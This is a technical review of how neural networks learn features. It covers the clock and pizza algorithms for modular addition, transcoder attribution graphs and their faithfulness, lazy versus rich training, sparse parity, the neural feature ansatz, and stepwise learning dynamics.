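Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. It saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all of the others right. Its embedding places each number a on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then needs the cosine and sine of the angle for the sum, which follow from two identities:

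cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

To score a possible answer c, the network computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so this last step is only a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

One frequency isn't enough in practice. At k = 14, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1, because 14 × 8 is 112 and a full turn is 113. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is too large by 8 would score about 1.4.

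The evidence for this account is strong at both ends of the network. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, performance improved slightly. Five cosine terms explained 95% of the variance in the output scores. They also found the cosines and sines of the sums along specific directions in the middle layer's activations, where the formula explained 93% to 98% of the variance. But these results don't explain how a layer of ReLUs multiplies cos(wa) by cos(wb).

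*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that some networks do something else. If a network's attention can't vary with the input, it simply averages the embeddings of a and b. The average of two points on a circle is the midpoint of the line between them:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint gives half the angle of the sum, so the middle layer only has to double it. The factor in front may be negative, which turns the point by 180 degrees, but doubling the angle makes that a full turn and so removes it. The score for an answer c then becomes

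|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the "pizza" algorithm, and the version with multiplication is the "clock". Only the pizza algorithm's score depends on a − b, and it fails when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, for example, 3 + 9 is 12 and 12 + 6 is 6, but both pairs have the same midpoint, the centre.

The evidence for the doubling step came from running every possible input, which shows that the layer doubles the angle but not how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked that out for networks with fixed attention that add modulo 59. Nearly every neuron deals with a single frequency. Its incoming weights shift the wave by some angle φ, its outgoing weights shift the result by almost exactly 2φ, and the values of φ spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral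 over φ:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve. Without the ReLU, the integral would be zero, because a wave and another of twice its frequency cancel over a full circle. Cutting off the negative half of a cosine leaves a row of humps, and those humps contain a wave of twice the original frequency, which the outgoing weights pick out.

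Using this account, Yip and colleagues could bound the layer's error from its weights, without running all the inputs. They found the same structure in another 150 networks. They also explained why the outputs of supposed pizza networks look more like the clock's. The networks use extra frequencies, each twice one of the main ones, which compensate where the midpoint lies near the centre. However, these networks had fixed attention, so the integral doesn't necessarily explain the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied.

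Research in 2026 made the distinction between the clock and pizza algorithms less clear. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a wide layer of ReLUs can add modulo any odd prime if each neuron gives the two numbers separate random shifts and its outgoing weights shift by the sum of both. Each neuron only adds its inputs, as in the pizza algorithm, but averaging over the shifts removes the dependence on a − b and produces the clock's scores. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that fitting formulas to outputs can't separate the algorithms, because the clock's formula explains 81% of the variance in pure pizza outputs, and vice versa. A more specific measure, of how little the score depends on a − b, had earlier given 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. The small networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* had values between 0.976 and 0.990, so their outputs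 are clearly clock-like, but this doesn't establish that their neurons multiply.

These revisions did not change the basic account, in which the embeddings and outputs consist of sines and cosines. The step between them took years to explain, even in a network with one task and a few hundred neurons, so some of the labels people give to a language model's intermediate features are probably wrong.

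### Attribution graphs

In language models, polysemantic neurons prevent researchers from reading circuits directly off the weights. One solution is to replace the neurons with the features of a transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time from a large learned set. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. They trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

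Replacing all of the MLP layers with the transcoder often changes the model's predictions. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original's only half the time, on prompts that excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add a correction at each layer equal to the transcoder's error there, which makes the activations match the original's exactly on that prompt.

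They also hold two other things fixed. One is the attention pattern, meaning how much each position draws from every other position. The other is the number by which each normalisation step divides the running vector. Both normally depend on the activations in a nonlinear way. With the attention pattern fixed, an attention layer only takes weighted sums, and with the divisor fixed, normalisation only multiplies by a constant. Since the transcoder has already replaced the MLP neurons, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The input to a feature t, before its own threshold, is

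hₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s and wₛₜ is the total weight over all routes from s to t. The sum also includes the prompt's tokens and the corrections. If a feature has activation 3 and weight 0.5, it contributes exactly 1.5. This is the formula from the start of the section again, except that the weights hold for one prompt only. An attribution graph is the resulting network of contributions, usually after researchers remove the many that hardly affect the output.

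Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has separate pathways for the last digit and the approximate size. On one pathway, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. On others, features for the rough size of each number activate features for a sum near 92. Together, the pathways produce 95. The model needs the pair feature for the same reason XOR needs a hidden layer. A feature computed in a single step from the separate numbers that turned on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also turn on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so the model can't compute a general "the sum is 5" feature that way.

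Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting features to the negative of their usual values in the original model. Suppressing the features for either number's last digit suppressed the last-digit pathway and left the size pathway mostly intact. When they suppressed the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. When they suppressed the 9, it answered 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6, and they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Even with arithmetic, they mislabeled some features at first. They thought the feature for endings 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5, because of the text that usually followed it.

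The method's largest gap comes from keeping attention fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", a language model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. At least in simpler models, the reason is that an attention head attends to the word that followed an earlier copy of the current word. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes this as a match between two features, "the current word is X" and "the previous word was X", though it presents the idea as work in progress. Similarly, when a model answers a multiple-choice question, the graph shows it copying the letter B, but not how it determined that B was correct.

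The corrections are another gap, because the graph includes their effects but doesn't explain them. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, corrections made up almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model sometimes gives an answer because something has switched a feature off.

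### Same outputs, different mechanism

A replacement model that matches the original model's activations on a prompt may still compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of changing activations in the two models. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

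Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can happen in a network whose exact mechanism is known. The network computes the absolute value of each input x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This is the difference network for XOR with x in place of x − y. A transcoder trained on varied data recovers ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) as two separate features for each input. Olah then made one input vector, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a new feature that turns on for p and outputs p, and the ordinary features for the first three inputs stopped turning on for p.

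On p, the transcoder gives the correct outputs but computes them differently from the original network. Suppose the new feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which equals 1 at p. If x₁ drops to 0.9, the original network's first output drops to 0.9 and the other two stay at 1, but in the transcoder all three drop to 0.9. The transcoder learned this feature because training rewards it for using few features at once, and this one replaces three. Olah removed the feature by also penalising differences between the transcoder and the original network in how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. That worked in the toy model, though some of the other features stayed slightly off, and Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in networks with superposition.

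Cross-layer transcoders can also skip intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* starts from a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with the XORs in the first layer and the AND in the second. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four inputs where the answer is true, and they wrote the final answer directly. Training encourages this because the penalty for letting an active feature write to another layer is much smaller than the penalty for activating a new feature there.

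Nobody knows the true circuits of real language models, so it is harder to establish whether this happens in them, and the evidence so far is indirect. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while a set of single-layer transcoders, also trained jointly, had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2, nearly all the contributions to the output came from features in the first two layers. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a milder case. For a question about Copenhagen, the single-layer transcoders had features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced each other over several layers, and the cross-layer version merged these interactions into features in the first layer. They consider the shorter paths easier to read, but acknowledge that the merged version may misrepresent the model.

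In a discussion of the XOR result, one reader said that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can give the same answers for all numbers and still be different methods. For anyone who wants to change a network as well as predict its output, the researchers have the better argument. Removing the second-layer neuron from the hand-built network breaks its output, and the transcoder's circuit doesn't show this because it has no active feature in that layer.

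## Learning features versus using fixed ones

A network can fit its training data without changing its features. A hidden layer with random weights already computes many arbitrary functions of the input, and training could leave that layer alone and fit only the weights that combine those functions into an output. The perceptron worked much like this, with fixed feature analysers. Theorists say that a network learns features when training changes its hidden representation in a way that depends on the task. They disagree about what else the term should require, but Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that everyone accepts that the hidden activations for a given input must at least change from their values at the start of training, a change researchers can check for without identifying any features.

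### A network with frozen features

Let θ stand for all of a network's weights and θ₀ for their initial values. If training moves the weights only a little, the output stays close to a linear approximation:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output for x changes with each weight. It depends on x in a complicated way, but training never alters it. The linearised model is therefore a weighted sum of fixed features, one for each weight in the network.

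Suppose the training data consist of one input x₁ with target y₁. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights along ∇f(x₁; θ₀), so it changes the output for any other input x in proportion to

K(x, x₁) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x₁; θ₀)

A function like K, which measures how similar two inputs are, is a kernel, and this one is the neural tangent kernel. Training stops when the output for x₁ reaches y₁. By then the output for x is

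f(x) = f₀(x) + [K(x, x₁) / K(x₁, x₁)] (y₁ − f₀(x₁))

where f₀ is the output before training. If the ratio in brackets is 0.3 and the output for x₁ rose by 2, the output for x rose by 0.6. With more examples, the formula uses the similarities between all pairs of them, but the kernel still determines every prediction, and anyone could have computed the kernel before training began.

### Lazy and rich training

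Very wide networks can behave almost exactly like this, in what is called the lazy regime. One example is a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, whose output is the sum of their activations, each multiplied by a random positive or negative weight. Terms with random signs mostly cancel, so the sum grows only in proportion to √n, and the standard scaling in effect divides it by √n to keep the output about the same size as n grows. Training changes the activations so that their effects on the output add up rather than cancel. To change the output by 1, each activation has to change by only about 1/√n, because n changes of that size, divided by √n, make 1. With 10,000 neurons, each changes by about 0.01. As n grows, these changes shrink toward zero and the linear approximation becomes exact in the limit.

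If the designer divides the sum by n instead, the same change in output requires each activation to change by about 1, however wide the network is. The hidden representation therefore has to change, so training is in the rich regime. Theorists at first studied only the lazy limit, but according to Simon and colleagues, it is now widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

The multiplier on the output matters in small networks too. The smallest example has one hidden weight u and one output weight v. For an input of 1, its output is

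f = α(uv − 1)

Both weights start at 1, so the output starts at 0, and the target is 1. Gradient descent treats u and v alike, so they stay equal, and training ends when α(u² − 1) = 1, which gives

u = √(1 + 1/α)

If α = 100, u ends at 1.005, a change of 0.5%. If α = 0.01, it ends at 10.05, a tenfold increase. The tangent kernel, α²(u² + v²), grows by 1% in the first case and by a factor of 101 in the second. The linearised model predicts u = 1 + 1/(2α), which is almost exactly right for α = 100. For α = 0.01 it predicts 51, but with both weights at 51 the real network would output 26 instead of 1.

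This network has only one hidden number, so it can rescale its feature but not replace it. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues (2019) in which neurons can also change direction. They trained a network of 200 neurons on two-dimensional inputs to match the outputs of a "teacher" network with three neurons. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the teacher's directions. With a multiplier of 30, the error still fell but the weights hardly moved, so a falling error doesn't show that a network is learning features.

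Lazy and rich training can also fit the same data with different functions. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, where each coefficient is built from products of two weights like uv. Among all the coefficients that fit the data, lazy training finds those with the smallest sum of squares, and rich training finds those with the smallest sum of absolute values. Suppose the only training example is the input (2, 1) with target 2, so that any coefficients with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fit. The lazy solution is (0.8, 0.4) and the rich one is (1, 0), which ignores the second input, an advantage if only a few inputs matter.

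Anguita and colleagues also show that smaller initial weights in earlier layers than in later ones let a network reuse its pretrained features during fine-tuning and still refine them. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to the linearised regime. If so, fine-tuning mostly recombines features the model already had.

### Four bits among a hundred

Some tasks are very hard with fixed features. In the sparse parity problem, the input is a list of d random bits, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner has to find out which k. XOR is the case k = 2. With 4 relevant bits among 100, there are 3,921,225 possible sets. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) notes that the label is uncorrelated with every smaller subset of the relevant bits, so predicting it from only three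 of the four is no better than guessing. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to the lack of simpler correlations to build on.

Forty examples are almost always enough to identify the right set of bits. A wrong set gives the right label half the time, so the chance that any wrong set fits all 40 is below 4 in a million. But finding the right set by elimination means checking millions of candidates. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that about k log d examples are enough in principle, but an algorithm that learns only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent roughly does, needs at least on the order of dᵏ examples.

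The tangent kernel of a wide network with random initial weights treats all bits alike, because shuffling the bits of two inputs in the same way doesn't change their similarity. It therefore gives all 3,921,225 candidate parities equal weight. The parities are also uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular vectors. After n examples, the kernel's prediction is a weighted sum of n fixed functions, K(x, x₁) to K(x, xₙ), which span at most n dimensions. Because these dimensions are split equally among the candidates, the prediction can explain on average at most n/3,921,225 of the variance in the labels. With 10,000 examples that is 0.26%, and explaining half the variance takes about two million examples.

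A network that can change its weights can also stop using the irrelevant bits. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) begins by constructing a network that solves the problem. For k = 4, the network has 16 neurons, one for each pattern of weights 1 and −1 on the relevant bits, and the weights on the irrelevant bits are zero. Each neuron raises its weighted sum to the fourth power, and its output weight is the product of its four nonzero input weights. When the network adds the results, everything cancels except the product of the four bits, which appears 16 × 24 times. The output is therefore always 384 or −384, with the same sign as the label.

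Training starts with random weights of 1 or −1 on all 100 bits. The gradient for one weight is the average of a product of three factors: the label, that weight's bit, and four times the cube of the neuron's weighted sum. For a relevant bit, the label times the bit equals the product of the other three relevant bits. The cube contains that product, so the average is 24 or −24. For an irrelevant bit, the label times the bit is a product of five bits. Each term in the cube involves at most three bits, so the average is exactly zero.

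On a single example, random variation of about 15,000 hides this difference. Averaging over about 400,000 examples reduces the variation to 24, and in general the number of examples needed grows like dᵏ⁻¹. The training method of Kou and colleagues ignores gradients below a threshold and uses only the sign of the rest, while weight decay shrinks the weights whose gradients are ignored. They prove that this method works and compare their guarantee with earlier ones. The table omits logarithmic factors and the dependence on the final error. In it, 2^Θ(k) means 2 raised to a power proportional to k.

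| Training method | Neurons | Examples | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, ReLU | 2^Θ(k) | d^(k+1) | d |
| Sign-based gradient descent, kth-power neurons | 2^Θ(k) | d^(k−1) | log d |
| Mean-field Langevin dynamics (gradient descent with added noise) | e^d | d | e^d |

The last method needs the fewest examples, but with 100 bits it would need about 10⁴³ neurons. The result for sign-based training assumes uniformly random bits, a k no larger than about √d, fresh examples at every step and fixed output weights. The bounds also leave out constants, so at d = 100 and k = 4 they don't prove that the network needs fewer than the kernel's two million examples. The network's proved advantage in examples grows roughly in proportion to d. Its advantage in size is clearer, because the number of neurons needed by methods based on the tangent kernel grows as a power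 of d, with an exponent at least proportional to k. Networks may also do better than the proved bounds. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that the optimal number of examples is of order d^max(k/2, 1), which here would be 10,000. In experiments with noisy training, *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) found that moderate noise reduces the number of examples required.

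If the bits aren't uniform, the problem can become much easier for networks. Suppose each bit is 1 three-quarters of the time. The label has a covariance of 0.09 with each relevant bit and zero with the others, so simple averages reveal which bits matter. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, used this kind of hint to prove a large gap between learned and fixed features. According to *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021), their inputs are a mixture of uniform ones and ones that reveal information about the relevant bits. A two-layer network reaches a small error in polynomially many steps in the number of bits. Any kernel method of polynomial size has a loss of at least 1/3, compared with a loss of 1 for always answering 0. The network's guarantee assumes unlimited data and doesn't extend to arbitrarily small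 errors. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, the label is the parity of three hidden variables that generate clustered inputs. The number of examples needed there hardly depends on d once d is large.

### The neural feature ansatz

Training on parity leaves large weights only on the bits that affect the answer. The neural feature ansatz extends this idea to trained networks in general (an ansatz is a formula that researchers assume first and check later). Let W be the weight matrix of the first layer. For an input direction z, the number zᵀWᵀWz measures how strongly the layer responds to a change along z. Let A be the average of ∇ₓf ∇ₓfᵀ over the data, where ∇ₓf is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Then zᵀAz measures how strongly the network's final output responds to the same change. The ansatz is

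WᵀW ∝ Aᵖ

for some positive power p, usually taken to be ½. A similar formula applies to deeper layers, with the previous layer's activations as the input. In the 16-neuron parity network it holds exactly. WᵀW has 16 on the diagonal for each relevant bit and zeros everywhere else, and A has 384² in the same four places.

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced the ansatz and reported correlations above 0.97 between its two sides in networks trained on four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting glasses. The match was closer in settings where theorists expect rich training. Because A can also be computed from models other than neural networks, this work led to an algorithm called the Recursive Feature Machine. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes the algorithm as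 fitting a kernel model, computing A from it, using A to adjust the kernel, and repeating. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) used this approach to learn modular arithmetic. Kernel methods can therefore learn features too, as long as the kernel can change.

Some similarity between the two sides of the ansatz is automatic, because W appears in both even before training. By the chain rule, ∇ₓf = Wᵀg, where g is the gradient with respect to the neurons' weighted sums, so A = WᵀGW, where G is the average of ggᵀ. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) trained a network whose first five layers were linear, and the cosine similarity rose from 0.915 at the start to 1.000. *Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) shows that the correlation is equivalent to an alignment between W and the gradients g, and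 explains how gradient descent produces it.

For linear networks, Tansley and colleagues prove that the ansatz holds exactly throughout training if the layers start out balanced in size, and that weight decay balances them over time if they don't. The power in the ansatz is 1/L for a network with L layers. For example, in a chain of L single neurons that all have weight w, the gradient is wᴸ and A is w²ᴸ, so raising A to the power 1/L gives w², which is WᵀW. The usual power of ½ is therefore right only for two layers, at least in linear networks.

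With ReLUs, the ansatz can fail even when a network fits its target perfectly. Tansley and colleagues consider f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs equally likely to fall in each of the four quadrants. Each neuron reads one input, so WᵀW is the identity matrix. Each input is positive half the time, and both are positive a quarter of the time, so

A = ¼ [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

No positive power of A is proportional to the identity. Adding a third neuron with input weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero changes WᵀW to [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and the ansatz then holds with p = 1. The new neuron has no effect on the output, so whether the ansatz holds depends on the network's weights as well as the function it computes.

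The same example shows that a high correlation can be misleading. With 100 inputs instead of two, WᵀW is still the identity, which scales all directions equally, but A is 101 times larger along the direction in which all inputs increase equally than along any direction perpendicular to it. The Pearson correlation between the entries of the two matrices is still exactly 1, because each matrix has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. The original experiments also used Pearson correlation. Real weight matrices are less regular, so the reported values are still evidence of a relationship, but they don't establish proportionality. Simon and colleagues call the ansatz heuristic and inexact, though often strikingly accurate about the directions a layer amplifies most.

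*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) offers an alternative for networks trained with weight decay. At convergence, the pull of weight decay on each weight balances the gradient of the loss. With a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared weights, this gives λW = −(average of γhᵀ), where h is the layer's input and γ is the gradient of the loss with respect to Wh. Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ gives an exact formula for WᵀW with no exponent to choose. The formula holds only at convergence, and it describes the sensitivity of the loss rather than that of the output.

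### Whether lazy networks learn features

The usual account of lazy training concerns single neurons, whose activations change less during training as the network gets wider, with the change approaching zero. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) argues that the layer as a whole still changes. If n activations each change by 1/√n, the activation vector moves a distance of √(n × 1/n) = 1, however large n is. The paper proves that the inner product h(x)·h(x′) between the last hidden layer's activation vectors for two inputs varies during training, and concludes that features can be defined in the lazy regime and that they evolve.

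St-Arnaud and colleagues were responding to Yang and Hu (2021), who found that word embeddings stay random in the lazy limit and are useless for completing analogies, while embeddings from rich training are useful. Yang and Hu analyzed a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, whereas St-Arnaud and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on text. At a width of 10,000, the last hidden layer moved by 4.9 on average, and the neuron that changed most moved by about 0.10. At a width of 30,000, the figures were 10.6 and 0.14. The theory predicts that single neurons move less as width increases, but here the largest movement grew, so these networks may not have been close to the lazy limit.

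The proof doesn't contradict the usual account either. If each of a layer's n activations is about 1, the activation vector has length about √n, so moving it by 1 is a 1% change when n is 10,000 and a smaller change in wider layers. Inner products are then about n and change by about 1. St-Arnaud and colleagues don't divide by n, so they count this as change, whereas most theorists would divide and find no change in the limit. Part of their argument also fixes the width of the last hidden layer while the other layers grow, so its neurons can keep moving.

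Even so, a tiny relative change can matter to a researcher who studies directions. The network's output is the amount of activation along one direction, set by the output weights, so the activations change as much along that direction as the output does. In the formula that St-Arnaud and colleagues start from, each neuron's change is proportional to its output weights, so in a network with one output, the whole layer moves along that direction. A probe could find a new feature there after lazy training, but the feature would be the network's output, calculated using a fixed kernel.

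### What inner products leave out

Theories of lazy and rich training mostly describe a layer by the inner products between its activation vectors for different inputs. In the imaginary fruit network, the lemon's vector is (2, 1) and the lime's is (2.4, −1.8). The inner product of the lemon with itself is 5, of the lime with itself 9, and of the two with each other 3. Let R be any rotation of the layer. Rotating both vectors changes their coordinates but not their inner product:

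(Rh(x))·(Rh(x′)) = h(x)·h(x′)

The next layer's weights can undo the rotation, so the network's output doesn't have to change either. Suppose the inner product of lemon and lime was 8 before training and 3 afterwards. We can conclude that the representation changed and that the network now separates the two fruits better. But we can't tell from inner products that yellowness lies along (0.6, 0.8), because a rotation would change that direction without changing any inner product. This is the only information missing, since two representations with identical inner products for all inputs can differ only by a rotation or a reflection.

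The inner products between a layer's activations don't determine how a feature is spread across its neurons, which can be the main question for interpretability. Suppose a layer of four neurons learns a feature with value s(x). The layer could represent the feature in one neuron, with activations (2s, 0, 0, 0), or across all four, with activations (s, s, s, s). Either way, the feature contributes 4s(x)s(x′) to the inner products. A researcher inspecting individual neurons would find the feature immediately in the first case but might miss it in the second. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) treats a neuron that specialises in a feature and a feature amplified across a whole layer as different patterns of feature learning. Its theory can distinguish them because it also describes how the activations of single neurons are distributed.

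The neural feature ansatz has the same limitation. It identifies which directions in a layer's input matter, but not how the layer's neurons divide them up, because (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW for any rotation R. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) give an example in *A Theory of Feature Learning in Kernel Models*. They fit a kernel model to Ux, where x is the input and U is a matrix that the model also learns. In one experiment with 50 inputs and 300 examples, the target depended only on x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + x₃ + x₅, plus noise. For many strengths of the penalty on the kernel model, U usually kept at most two dimensions, although the training didn't penalise it for keeping more. They prove that if the penalty is small enough and the irrelevant part of the input is independent of the relevant part, then as the data grow, U becomes almost certain to keep the right number of dimensions, and the subspace it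 keeps converges to the relevant one. But their objective depends on U only through UᵀU, so rotating U's output gives an equally good solution. With enough data, the method therefore closely approximates the plane that contains the two sums, but it doesn't give either sum its own coordinate.

Sometimes even the network's outputs can't settle the matter. A network that squares its weighted sums could compute x₁² + x₂² from the two inputs separately, or as

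((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

These are equal for every input, so no amount of data could distinguish them. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, say this kind of symmetry explains an earlier failure to recover a teacher network's features. They calculate that individual directions can be recovered with enough data when the teacher has S-shaped (tanh) neurons, which lack the symmetry. The nonlinear function can therefore single out directions that inner products leave undetermined. The theory of rich and lazy training doesn't yet explain how such directions relate to the features that interpretability researchers look for, and Simon and colleagues list this as an open problem in the field.

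## Which features are learned, in what order and how strongly

In the rich regime, where training changes the hidden representation, a network rarely learns all its features at once. It tends to learn strong and simple patterns first, and the features for those patterns often remain the most prominent after training. Theorists understand the order best in linear networks, because they can solve the training equations exactly.

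### Why learning comes in steps

Suppose a network has two inputs, two outputs and a hidden layer with no nonlinear function. The inputs are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the targets are

y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂
y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂

If y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂, adding the equations gives y₁ + y₂ = 3(x₁ + x₂), and subtracting them gives y₁ − y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The data therefore contain a pattern of strength 3, which links the sums, and a pattern of strength 1, which links the differences. In larger problems, a singular value decomposition of the correlations between inputs and outputs finds the patterns and their strengths.

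The network represents each pattern by a product u = ab, where a is the weight that carries the pattern into the hidden layer and b is the weight that carries it out. Training ends when u equals the pattern's strength s. Gradient descent on the squared error changes a at a rate proportional to b(s − u), and b at a rate proportional to a(s − u). If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and

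τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where the time constant τ is shorter when the learning rate is higher. Growth is slow at first because u is small, and slow again at the end because little error remains. The pattern reaches half its final strength at

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/u₀ − 1)

where u₀ is the starting value of u. From u₀ = 0.01, the pattern with s = 3 takes about 0.95τ and the one with s = 1 about 2.30τ. When the stronger pattern is half learned, the weaker one has only reached 0.06. Without the hidden layer, the equation would be τ · du/dt = s − u, and both patterns would be half learned at 0.69τ. The delay arises because each weight's rate of change is proportional to the other weight.

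Between the two steps, the network predicts roughly 1.5(x₁ + x₂) for both outputs. For the input (1, 0) it gives (1.5, 1.5) instead of (2, 1), so it has learned what the outputs have in common but not how they differ. With u₀ = 0.01, the steps still overlap somewhat. If u₀ is one millionth, the patterns are half learned at 2.49τ and 6.91τ, but each takes as long as before to rise from 5% to 95% of its strength, so the error hardly changes for about 2.5τ between the two rises.

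Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived these long plateaus and rapid transitions. The review *Neural networks* (2023) notes that exact solutions exist for linear networks of any depth. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, applied the same mathematics to a linear network that received the sines and cosines of two angles. The target was 1 when both angles were between 0 and 180 degrees, and 0 otherwise. The only pattern in these data with nonzero strength is the sum of the two sines, and its growth closely followed the predicted S-shaped curve. The network can't compute this function exactly, but it learns a feature suited to the task and ignores the cosines. Simon and colleagues compare solvable cases like linear networks to the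 hydrogen atom, which helped physicists understand atoms they couldn't solve exactly.

### Nonlinear networks

A plateau occurs near a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero although a better setting lies nearby. One example is all weights at zero. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows that wide networks have many such points. If a wide network copies the best solution of a one-neuron network and keeps the weights of its other neurons at zero, its gradient is also zero. Neurons with identical weights also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. A wide network that starts with small weights can therefore behave like a narrow one for a long time, then start using one or a few more neurons. The same argument applies to convolutional kernels and attention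 heads. In this account, a simple solution is one that needs few neurons, kernels or heads.

The steps can have different causes. In linear networks they come from differences in the strengths of the patterns, but in networks that square their weighted sums, and in a simplified form of attention, they come from differences in the random starting weights. A weight that obeys dv/dt = v² grows faster the larger it already is. If it starts at 0.01, it reaches 1 at t = 99, when one that started at 0.008 has reached only about 0.04. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, making all the patterns equally strong removed every plateau except the first in a linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention network. Adding attention heads also shortened them, because the largest starting weights were then closer together.

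Large random starting weights weaken the steps in all these networks, and tanh networks probably don't generally have them. But a smooth loss curve doesn't prove that training was lazy. When Zhang and colleagues started a linear network with large weights already confined to the right number of patterns, the error fell smoothly and fast, yet it learned the solution typical of rich training.

Their analysis of training over time covers only two-layer networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study how training leaves the first plateau in deep ReLU networks. In the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ's weight matrix is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. This favours simple solutions, but only weakly, since the guaranteed factor is only 2 in layer 16.

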